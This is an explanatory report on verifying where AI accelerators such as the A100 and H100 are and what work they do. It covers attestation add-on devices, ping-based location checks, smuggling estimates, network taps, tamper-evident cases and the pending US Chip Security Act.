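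The device has its own root of trust, with a key its vendor installs at manufacture, and can sign a report on its own firmware and the state of the host. Data travel unencrypted between the device and the accelerator, so the design puts both in a sealed case with pressure and temperature sensors and includes the sensor readings in the signed report.

Wang and colleagues built a prototype on a programmable chip and tested it with five accelerators: NVIDIA's A100 and T4, an NVIDIA gaming GPU, a Tenstorrent N150d and an Enflame S60. With small models of 1.3 or 7 billion parameters and one request at a time, responses took at most 2.4% longer on any accelerator. Larger models, of 32 to 83 billion parameters, took 2.14% to 4.76% longer on the A100. Also on the A100, the total time for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose by 0.05% to 5.67%, with the largest increases when the model handled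 many requests together. The delay before the first word of output rose by up to 6.13%.

These overheads are small, but the tests covered only running finished models. Each device serves a single accelerator, and the design does not yet support the SXM modules in which NVIDIA sells many Hopper GPUs. We can therefore learn little from the results about a large training cluster, where thousands of GPUs constantly exchange data.

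ccAI supports claims about the identity and firmware of the added device, and about the software in the virtual machine. It assumes that the accelerator's own firmware is genuine, and for accelerators with no root of trust Wang and colleagues suggest a software check such as SAGE. It provides no evidence of location. The design should protect a customer against a cloud provider's administrators and against someone who intercepts PCIe traffic. It is weaker against an owner who wants to do undeclared work, because the owner can remove the device and use the accelerator as before. The signed reports would then stop, or the sensors would record the opened case. If the owner loaded older firmware onto the device, its measurements would change and a verifier could reject the report.

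A device outside the accelerator could also control which jobs run. *WADJET* (2026) describes a gate that checks a whole job before letting it start on an unmodified accelerator. This would provide stronger evidence of what work the accelerator does, but the design is for accelerators built on programmable chips, not data-centre GPUs.

### Why an update cannot supply the missing key

An outsider can trust a fused key because the manufacturer put it in the chip and certified the matching public key before the owner had the chip. If NVIDIA sent a secret key to an A100 now, the key would pass through the owner's machine, and the owner could copy it.

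Each A100 could instead generate its own key, so no secret would have to be sent. This is easy to do, since Ivanov and colleagues' program drew 256 random bits from an A100 in about 8 milliseconds. But NVIDIA would receive only a public key and a claim that it came from an A100, and the owner could have produced both on a laptop.

A firmware signature lets the chip check that the firmware came from NVIDIA. NVIDIA still can't check that the firmware is running on a real chip, because the owner can study the same file and write a program that gives the same replies.

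A deadline like SAGE's would rule out the laptop, but not another fast GPU, and the key that SAGE sets up is only temporary. Fingerprints come closer to a real substitute because they measure differences that date from manufacture. An update can supply the program that measures these differences, but someone must make the first recording while certain which chip they are measuring. For a chip already in service, that means taking it out of the owner's control.

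A manufacturer could add a key to an older chip by taking the chip into custody, having it generate the key, and storing the key in memory that the owner cannot read, if the chip has any to spare. The manufacturer would have to handle every chip individually. The alternative is to keep the key in a separate device, as ccAI does, but an outside verifier would then need evidence that the device and the chip have stayed together.

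## Can signal timing show where an older chip is?

Signal timing can show that a chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server if the chip has a protected key to sign its reply. It could therefore work on an H100 but not on an A100. In this method, called ping-based location verification, a server at a known place (a landmark) sends the chip a short message and times the signed reply.

### How many chips go missing

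Smuggling is the main reason governments want such checks. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is equal to about 6% of the number of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs NVIDIA had shipped outside China by October 2025. The true number is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which sets a minimum, but nobody knows whether they account for half of the total or a tenth.

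Trade data give a partial check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. AI Frontiers reports that smugglers sent more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that price per chip, the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian data would be about 85,000 chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, give a much higher total of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips that ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million chips.

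Exporters easily lose track of chips, because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced smuggling routes into China through university purchases and through Southeast Asia. Many of the smuggled chips are probably Hopper GPUs, since NVIDIA had shipped more Hopper than Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. A location check that worked only on newer chips would miss these Hopper GPUs.

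### From a delay to a distance

Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The delay before a reply arrives therefore sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The signal travels to the chip and back, so the total distance is divided by two. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds and the processing time is negligible, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. If the chip needs at least 2 of those milliseconds to sign its reply, the limit falls to 800 km.

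The verifier should subtract only the chip's shortest possible signing time, because every millisecond subtracted lowers the distance limit by 100 km. If the owner could sign faster than the verifier assumed, the chip could be farther away than the limit. Subtracting nothing is always safe, but gives a looser limit.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an example using real network delays. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip is within 933 km of Osaka and cannot be in China. If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time is 24.24 milliseconds and the limit is 4,848 km. That range includes Shanghai and all of Japan, so the company can't show that the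 chip is still in Japan, but the result doesn't prove that it has left.

A quick reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow reply does not prove that it is far away, because the owner can always add delay. Alpay and Alpay also stress this limit.

Ordinary network detours add delay too. IAPS traced a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. In a more extreme case, IAPS puts the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai at about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. By the formula, a chip with a 356-millisecond round trip must be within 35,600 km. That limit is correct but doesn't help the verifier locate the chip, because no two points on Earth are that far apart.

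Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. Suppose two landmarks are 500 km apart and signal timing puts the chip within 300 km of each. The circles overlap in a strip about 330 km long and 100 km wide at its widest. A detour on the way to one landmark enlarges only that landmark's circle.

For export controls, one landmark can be enough if it is closer to the chip than to any restricted country. IAPS expects that a few dozen landmarks could cover the world, with most of the effort in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe. Border regions are the hardest. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a chip would have to reply to a landmark in Gdańsk within about 1 millisecond.

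### Estimates are sharper than limits but easier to fool

Many location methods estimate a device's position rather than only setting a maximum distance to it. They use the usual delays between known landmarks to find the location that best matches the device's measured delays. Recent algorithms have a median error below 10 km where landmarks are dense, according to IAPS.

These estimates depend on traffic behaving normally, which a smuggler can prevent. IAPS cites an experiment in which added delays moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A private fibre line can also make a chip seem closer than it is, by carrying replies faster than the public internet would.

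A strict limit is much harder to cheat. Added delay only enlarges the circle, and a private fibre line doesn't help because the formula already assumes a direct fibre route. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a protocol for proving a computer's location, also converts each delay into the greatest distance it could represent.

Radio and laser links can be faster than fibre, because light travels at about 300 km per millisecond outside glass. A verifier could use that speed in the formula, since no link can exceed it, but the Tokyo chip's circle would then grow from 933 km to about 1,400 km, enough to reach China. IAPS expects that perhaps more than half of the chips that are where their owners say they are would fail such a strict test. With either speed, the test also depends on the landmarks being secure, since someone who controls a landmark can make it report false times.

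### Proving which chip replied

A smuggler could move an H100 from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer behind to answer the landmark. The computer would pass the check if the reply needed no key, but if the reply needed the H100's signature, the computer would have to forward the message to Shenzhen and wait. The two cities are about 2,500 km apart, so this would add at least 25 milliseconds by fibre. The delay would be detectable if the landmark normally received replies within a few milliseconds.

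For Hopper, this depends mostly on whether NVIDIA will provide the firmware update. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that developers have already built a rudimentary prototype for the H100. NVIDIA's own version will reportedly appear first on Blackwell.

Fleet Intelligence already uses communication delays to assess location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). But when a Hopper GPU has confidential-computing mode off, Fleet Intelligence gets no signed evidence from it, so a short delay presumably shows where the server's software is running, not which GPUs are in the server. NVIDIA also has not said which GPU generations its new rule for foreign cloud companies covers, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers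 100K GPUs* (2026), so it is unclear whether the rule applies to Hopper.

Tee and Happel warn that an attacker might extract even a protected key from the chip, so protecting the key might not stop a government with a good laboratory. A device in an approved country could then respond using a copy of the key, and the timing would show that device's location rather than the chip's.

For the A100 and earlier chips, the closest substitute for a key is a manufacturing fingerprint. Alpay and Alpay combined such fingerprints with timing and located a B200 to within 79 km and a V100 to within 298 km. The V100's result was less precise because its nearest landmark was farther away, not because the chip was older. However, Alpay and Alpay recommend the method for cooperative operators, which excludes smugglers.

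The fingerprint also has to be fast, and Tee and Happel's takes about 2.9 seconds to compute on an H200. A 1% variation in that time would be 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km in the formula. An owner could hide a move within that variation, or gain time by running the chip faster than normal. Until someone develops a much quicker or steadier fingerprint, a regulator who wants to locate an A100 will probably have to rely on people looking at it.

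### How timing compares with the alternatives

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026) compares five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. The criteria are whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four.

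The other methods all fail on security, and some also fail on verifiability or accuracy. Satellite positioning can be accurate to a few metres, but IAPS notes that researchers built a device for about $200 that fakes the signals. The signals also may not reach a chip inside a data centre. An internet address is just as easy to fake.

Avellar and Grunewald rate some of the same methods for effectiveness, and mostly agree with CSET:

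| Method | Meets all four of CSET's criteria? | Effectiveness, by Avellar and Grunewald's rating | Possible for a chip with no key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes | High | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | No | High | Yes |
| Video inspection | No | Medium | Yes |
| Inventory management tools | No | Not rated | Depends on the tool |
| Satellite positioning | No | Not rated | Yes, with a receiver |
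| Location from network connections | No | Not rated | Yes |
| Ping-based check | Yes | High | No |

The main disagreement is about mail-in inspections. Avellar and Grunewald propose that US officials pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy or consulate. If the owner of a large fleet had diverted 10% of its chips, 30 random requests would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. But the owner could send a replica, or another chip with the missing chip's serial number on it. Avellar and Grunewald would train embassy staff to spot these substitutes. The staff could get a signed report from an H100, but not from an A100.

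Physical inspectors have a similar problem. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers with manufacturer labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works, and suggest attestation from a powered-on chip as a stronger test. For an A100, inspectors could check only the label and whether the machine works.

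CSET recommends running ping-based checks from one central system and following up on suspicious results with physical inspections. One reason is that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in the researchers' simulations. That comparison is of little help with chips that have no key, because only inspections can identify them. NVIDIA will also combine the two methods, carrying out on-site checks alongside its software, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

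According to press reports, CSET says ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. The figure is plausible but second-hand, since Voltgrid News took it from Tech Times. Twenty miles (32 km) corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. *VerLoc* (2021), a system for locating computers in decentralised networks, also treats an accuracy of tens of kilometres as good enough in most cases to tell which country a machine is in. That accuracy would not distinguish two neighbouring data centres.

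### What location leaves out

Critics object that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore. An American firm might be using it for cloud services, or a middleman linked to China might be using it alongside other GPUs to train a model. A location check would give the same result in both cases.

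Supporters reply that the checks are meant to give investigators leads, so they don't need to settle such questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls at the Commerce Department, has few staff for the number of chips it oversees. Its investigators could look first at chips that stop responding or start responding late. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the checks would also make smuggling more expensive, though how much smuggling this would deter is "unknowable".

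Location checks work well against smuggling, but they don't help with remote access. If a Chinese company rents a GPU in Singapore over the internet, the GPU is where it should be, so checking its location produces no lead. Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, user and use as three separate things to verify. For users and uses, they propose customer background checks and audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide.

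Tech Policy Press also argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the requirements of the proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The H100 prototype also suggests that the basic technique is feasible on chips with keys. It is harder to know whether it would work reliably across millions of chips.

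A location check also can't locate a chip that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald note that chips in transit or in a warehouse cannot answer, so a chip that smugglers divert on the way to its buyer would appear only as one that never came online. To notice that it is missing, someone needs records of which chips exist and where each should be. CSET would make one body responsible for those records, even when a chip changes hands several times.

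A missing reply is especially hard to interpret for older chips, because many will stop answering for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 H100s would lose about 450 chips a year to hardware faults alone, and more as owners retired old servers. A smuggler could report stolen chips as broken, so a regulator would need to see the broken chips or some other proof of disposal. Chips already in China are even harder to find, because their owners have no reason to install the update that would make them answer.

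## What can be added around a chip that cannot vouch for itself?

An accelerator that cannot sign a report still receives its instructions and sends its results over cables. Equipment on those cables can record the traffic, and guards can check that there is no other route. This could work for an A100 as well as for a Blackwell GPU, because the evidence doesn't depend on a key inside the chip. It would also provide evidence about the work the chip does, which ordinary attestation doesn't. But the whole data centre would have to be under guard, and nobody has yet built a complete system of this kind.

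*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) sets out a design for such a system. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The design assumes an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. The prover may want to break the rules in secret, and the verifier may want to steal the prover's models and data.

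### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question, and a group of a few hundred A100s produces the answer. A network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints traffic, sits on the link between this group and the outside world. The first stage runs all the time:

1. The question arrives and the answer leaves over the tapped link, mixed with file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' traffic. The tap does not try to tell these apart.
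2. The tap computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets. These hashes are cryptographic commitments. They reveal nothing useful by themselves, but if the operator later presents altered data, the hash will not match.
3. The hashes travel to the verifier over an optical fibre. A splitter gives the operator a copy, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
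4. The operator keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which piece of work.

At any later time, the verifier may happen to pick this stretch of traffic for a random check:

5. The verifier sends its choice of hashes over a one-way link into a sealed auditing environment inside the operator's own data centre.
6. The operator supplies the matching data, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
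7. The environment contains at least three separate computer systems. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each checks the data against the hashes.
8. Each system runs the model again on the same question and compares the result with the recorded answer.
9. Software checks the work against the agreed rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
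10. The systems compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, the result may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

If the data are missing or do not match the hashes, the operator has failed the check. If the second run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the work, or there may have been a technical fault, such as a random memory error. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate such cases, and Cankaya does not specify how.

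The second run has to match the first exactly. This is difficult because AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The operator therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. With these details, Cankaya reproduced the original arithmetic in software for Qwen3 4B, a small language model. The auditing environment could also use another A100 for the second run.

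The commitments can reveal the text they cover if each hash covers too little of it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, point out that if each hash covered a single token (a word or part of one), the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look for a match. Their solution is to make each hash cover more text, for instance 100 packets.

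### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Cankaya advises against trying to build a complex chip that both states would trust. Researchers have hidden a backdoor in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

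One design gives each side its own processors and lets the other side check what those processors send. The only parts that both sides must be able to inspect and trust are simple physical ones, such as optical splitters and enclosures. In its simplest form, a splitter is two glass fibres fused together, with no circuits that could hide a program.

The verifier might still use its tap to smuggle out secrets through the timing or wavelength of the tap's light pulses. To prevent this, the operator's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at a different time. The verifier gets a copy of the new signal and can check that the operator has not changed any hashes.

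The operator might also try to hide messages in packet headers, which the hashes don't cover. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that overwrites the free fields in these headers, using random numbers where necessary. Neither side can choose these numbers, because both commit to a value before either reveals theirs, and the gateway then combines the two values.

A similar precaution lets the auditors use ordinary GPUs for the second run. The verifier's small, trusted computer sends a GPU the question but withholds the recorded answer, so a compromised GPU can't fake a match.

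### What guards and inspectors have to do

The operator could bypass the tap with a second cable or a hidden radio. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the tap's cables, everyone who enters and the equipment they touch. Sensors would also scan for suspicious radio and acoustic signals. Inspectors would randomly check the optical parts, the sensors and any seals, and confirm who made each device. They could take an optical part to a laboratory but would not have to examine the circuits inside the accelerators.

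The guards and inspectors partly make up for an older chip's missing key. A tap can't identify which A100 produced an answer, but inspectors can record which servers are behind the tap, and guards can make sure nobody swaps them. This also shows where the chips are. But the result is only as reliable as the guards, whereas a signed report from an H100 doesn't depend on them.

The auditing environment needs stricter protection than the rest of the site because it contains equipment controlled by the verifier and handles the operator's secrets. Even a leak of a few bits could matter. But the environment might fill only three server racks, which would be easier to guard than a whole data centre.

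### How many violations would random checks catch?

If a share p of all workloads breaks the rules, and the verifier checks n workloads at random, the chance of catching at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 workloads break the rules. If the verifier checks 1% of the workloads, or 10,000, it has about a 63% chance of catching at least one violation (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Checking 3% would raise the chance to 95%. If the operator broke the rules at the same rate for five days, checking 1% each day would give the verifier an over 99% chance of catching at least one violation.

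These odds matter because an operator who cheats and wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid detection every time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain.

The formula assumes that a check always detects a violation. If checks detected only half of the violations they examined, the chance in the first example would fall from 63% to 39%. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is straightforward, but detecting a forbidden use may require another AI model to judge the text, and the operator might be able to trick that model.

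The number of checks needed depends on the share of violations the verifier wants to rule out, not on the size of the data centre. With 3,000 clean checks, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of workloads break the rules. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 GPUs that handle about 17 billion requests a day. About 11,000 clean checks would rule out a violation rate above 0.028%, but that rate would still allow nearly 5 million violations a day. This might be tolerable for a rule about ordinary chatbots but not for one about cyberattacks.

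Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its data, might eventually replace the auditing environment. One method took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 of these GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. But current methods do not reproduce the original chip's rounding, so Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup plan.

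### What could still get past the tap

Even with a perfect tap, an operator could hide data in a chatbot's answers. A model usually has several reasonable choices for its next word, and the operator could use those choices as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if the second run is only approximate, about 0.1 bits per token could escape. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer, but it shows why an exact second run is important. Faked hardware failures could carry only about a kilobit a day.

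*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, another 2026 proposal, focuses on limiting hidden messages in the outputs. Its scheme also records commitments to the traffic and challenges randomly chosen outputs. The verifier then measures how well a permitted computation predicts each token, since a predictable token leaves little room for a hidden message.

A group of chips could secretly run some forbidden computations for days and send out only a short result. To make this harder, the verifier could account for all of the chips' working time or check that they hold no undeclared data. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes experiments with the second approach on a tray of H200s. The verifier sends enough random numbers to fill the machine's memory and then asks for them back. The machine can return them only if it has overwritten nearly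 everything else. Amodo wants this to take minutes, but says that some memory may be impossible to wipe.

Training is harder to monitor than a chatbot service. When a few hundred chips answer questions, most of the heavy traffic stays within the group. A training run may involve thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so the taps must go either around the whole cluster or on the much faster links inside it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, expects that taps on these internal links will have to sample traffic at random. Splitters can copy the light in some optical fibres, but a tap on a copper cable has to read the signal electronically. Cankaya expects such a tap to need at least a year of preparation before manufacture.

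Limiting the speed of the links would be simpler. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference (running finished models). A limit could block large training runs while letting a chatbot service continue, but it would not show which model the chips were running or what people used it for.

### Seals, cameras and sealed cases

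Tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, would be fairly simple to adapt for servers, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Most data centres already have cameras. Skilled attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but it would be hard to do so on a large fraction of a data centre's servers without anyone noticing. Seals only help if someone inspects them, and they don't stop the owner from using a server after breaking its seal.

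A tamper-responsive case can erase secret keys or destroy the accelerator as soon as it detects tampering. It may contain a mesh of fine wires whose electrical properties change if someone cuts through it. On an A100, the case would mainly protect keys in the added equipment. To destroy the chip, engineers could retrofit capacitors that apply excess voltage. Another method permanently alters tiny connections throughout the chip, but it is possible only if the manufacturer builds it in.

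The case also has to let heat out, and a modern accelerator can give off 1,200 watts. A larger case is easier to fit around existing cooling equipment but has to be opened more often. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a case around one eight-GPU server would have to be opened to replace a failed GPU about once in 28 years, and a sealed room with 10,000 GPUs about every eight days.

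*Technical Options* counts four devices on the market with the highest US security rating for tamper protection. IBM and Private Machines sell them, and nobody has publicly broken any of them. But they are built for security processors much smaller than AI hardware, and a state could probably defeat even the best current cases, according to the report. Cases and seals would therefore support guards in an international agreement rather than replace them.

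### A separate processor that checks the rules

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), in which a small guarantee processor would do much of the auditor's job from inside a sealed case it shares with one or more accelerators. The processor would monitor the accelerators' data and could sign a statement that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number or the model. Unlike a passive tap, it could also stop work that breaks a rule.

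Whether this counts as a retrofit depends on where the processor goes. *Technical Options* compares several places:

| Place for the guarantee processor | Possible on existing hardware? | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator's chip or circuit board | No | Best access to data and hardest to remove | Needs the manufacturer's help and years of preparation |
| In an open PCIe slot | Yes, if a slot is free | May be able to read the accelerator's memory | An attacker might fake the data it reads |
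| In place of the network card | Yes, if the server allows a swap | Sees traffic to other servers and could block it | Large cloud companies would have to replace custom equipment |
| In place of the server-management module | Yes, on servers with a replaceable module | Easy to swap and can read power use | Sits off the main data path, so it is easier to deceive |

The PCIe version has a problem with Hopper GPUs, because their confidential-computing mode blocks other devices from reading the GPU's memory. NVIDIA might have to change this. Like the ccAI device, all the retrofitted versions would need a sealed case or similar protection to stop the owner from unplugging them.

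FlexHEGs are more ambitious than taps because every party has to trust the processor that makes the decision. *Technical Options* suggests an open design, or three processors from different manufacturers that vote on each result. The second option, which is close to Cankaya's approach, would reduce the risk from a single hidden backdoor, but three processors running the same faulty rule-checking program would all make the same mistake.

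### What engineers have built so far

Many of the separate parts already exist. For example, the German stock exchange uses 60 tapping devices to record and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University have turned a programmable network switch into a device that removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing. But nobody has built a version of that device with fixed circuits, which Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need.

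The complete gateway exists only as a simulation written in Python, which handled about 39 megabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, deliberately on the high side, that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could send out 40 gigabytes a second, about 8,000 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because many gateways would share that load and commercial hardware is far faster than the simulation. It is less certain that the design would withstand a determined attack.

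Two projects are now assembling larger systems. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200s. According to MIRI, Amodo has also built a prototype that limits a server tray's bandwidth. *Technical Options* mentions a prototype for FlexHEGs that measures an accelerator's power use in detail, but gives no results.

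Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the other project, in which the startup will retrofit two servers that each hold eight H100s. An added module will start before the rest of the server, check the server's firmware and sign its power readings. A government-funded institute will attack the system without showing Lucid its test plan in advance. The 18-month project's targets are to estimate the amount of computation from power use with an error of at most 10%, and to detect any unauthorised move of the GPUs.

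The testbed also relies on the H100's own attestation to show which model it has loaded, so that check would not work on an A100. Lucid adds that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators. It cites a progress review by Amodo that gives a "not on track" rating to physical security, the secure installation of taps and the security of the computers that repeat the work.

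### How the approaches compare

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at RAND and other institutions, compares six approaches, which it calls layers. It covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that one can catch what another misses.

| Layer | Can it cover chips already in service? | Main advantage | Main weakness |
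|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Only if the chip has secure versions; others may need replacing | Most detailed view of the chip's work | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Yes, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chip | Engineers can design them for security | Hard to install, secure and analyse |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Yes | Do not depend on the chip's own reports | Probably need separate trusted computers to check the declared work |
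| Whistleblower programmes | Yes | Simple and nearly ready | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Yes | One state may be able to act alone | Other states may be unable to check the findings |

Going by the table, taps and sensors suit older chips better than anything inside the accelerator. But according to the RAND paper, it will probably remain possible to evade both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, although it is unclear how well they would work.

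They could also help find hidden data centres, which a tap cannot do because someone must first know where to install it. A secret site full of A100s would still need people to build it, supply it with power and repair its servers, and any of them might reveal it.

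## What do laws and company rules ask of chips already sold?

The Chip Security Act, the main US proposal for checking on exported AI chips, was still a bill on 8 December 2026. In the drafts that set out its terms, the main duty applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, so it would probably not cover a chip that stays with the same owner abroad. NVIDIA has its own rule for cloud companies outside the United States, but it has not said whether the rule covers older GPUs.

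### How far the Chip Security Act has got

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the act in the House as H.R. 3447 in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton leads it in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, but accounts of the vote differ. Huizenga's office, in *UNANIMOUS*, reported a count of 42–0. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which produces no tally. The official record, the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026), lists the bill as ordered reported, as amended, but gives no count, and neither does the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Members may have held a recorded vote after the voice vote, but the legal result is the same.

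Supporters then tried to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Huizenga filed an amendment to do this in June, and the House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

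Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. It includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote as soon as that week. The official copy, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), did not yet show a bill number.

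Shepardson and Freifeld describe new requirements for businesses to track their chips, but give no deadlines or exemptions. Huizenga's June amendment is therefore the best guide to the details, though the final terms may differ.

### What the drafts would require

Since 2025, the act's deadline has become longer and its requirements more flexible. The original House bill, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks. The Senate bill had the same deadline, and the U.S. Congress text defines a "chip security mechanism" in the same broad words, as any security mechanism based on software, firmware, hardware or physical protection. In July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to one year and listed audits and company certifications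 as acceptable mechanisms.

The June 2026 version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The table compares it with the earlier texts.

| Version | Chips covered | Deadline for checks | Reporting duty | Chips exported before enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Advanced chips and computers in listed export-control categories | 180 days | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering; 180 days | No exemption clause, but checks apply only before a later export, re-export or transfer |
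| Draft substitute, July 2025 | Similar categories, limited to products marketed for AI data centres | One year | Same duty; one year | Same as May 2025 |
| Committee text, March 2026 | Advanced AI chips under export control | One year | Firms must supply information on request; other duties unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 | Data-centre chips and computers in listed categories, or close equivalents, outside the United States | One year | Commerce may require reports when a check fails | No exemption clause; checks apply to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers |

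The categories depend mainly on performance, not age. The A100, for example, has been in 3A090, the main category for advanced chips, since the United States created that category in October 2022. Lacking a protected key therefore doesn't take an old chip out of the act's scope.

Under the June amendment, Commerce would start an assessment on the day the act became law. It would report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. Rehman points out that these are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

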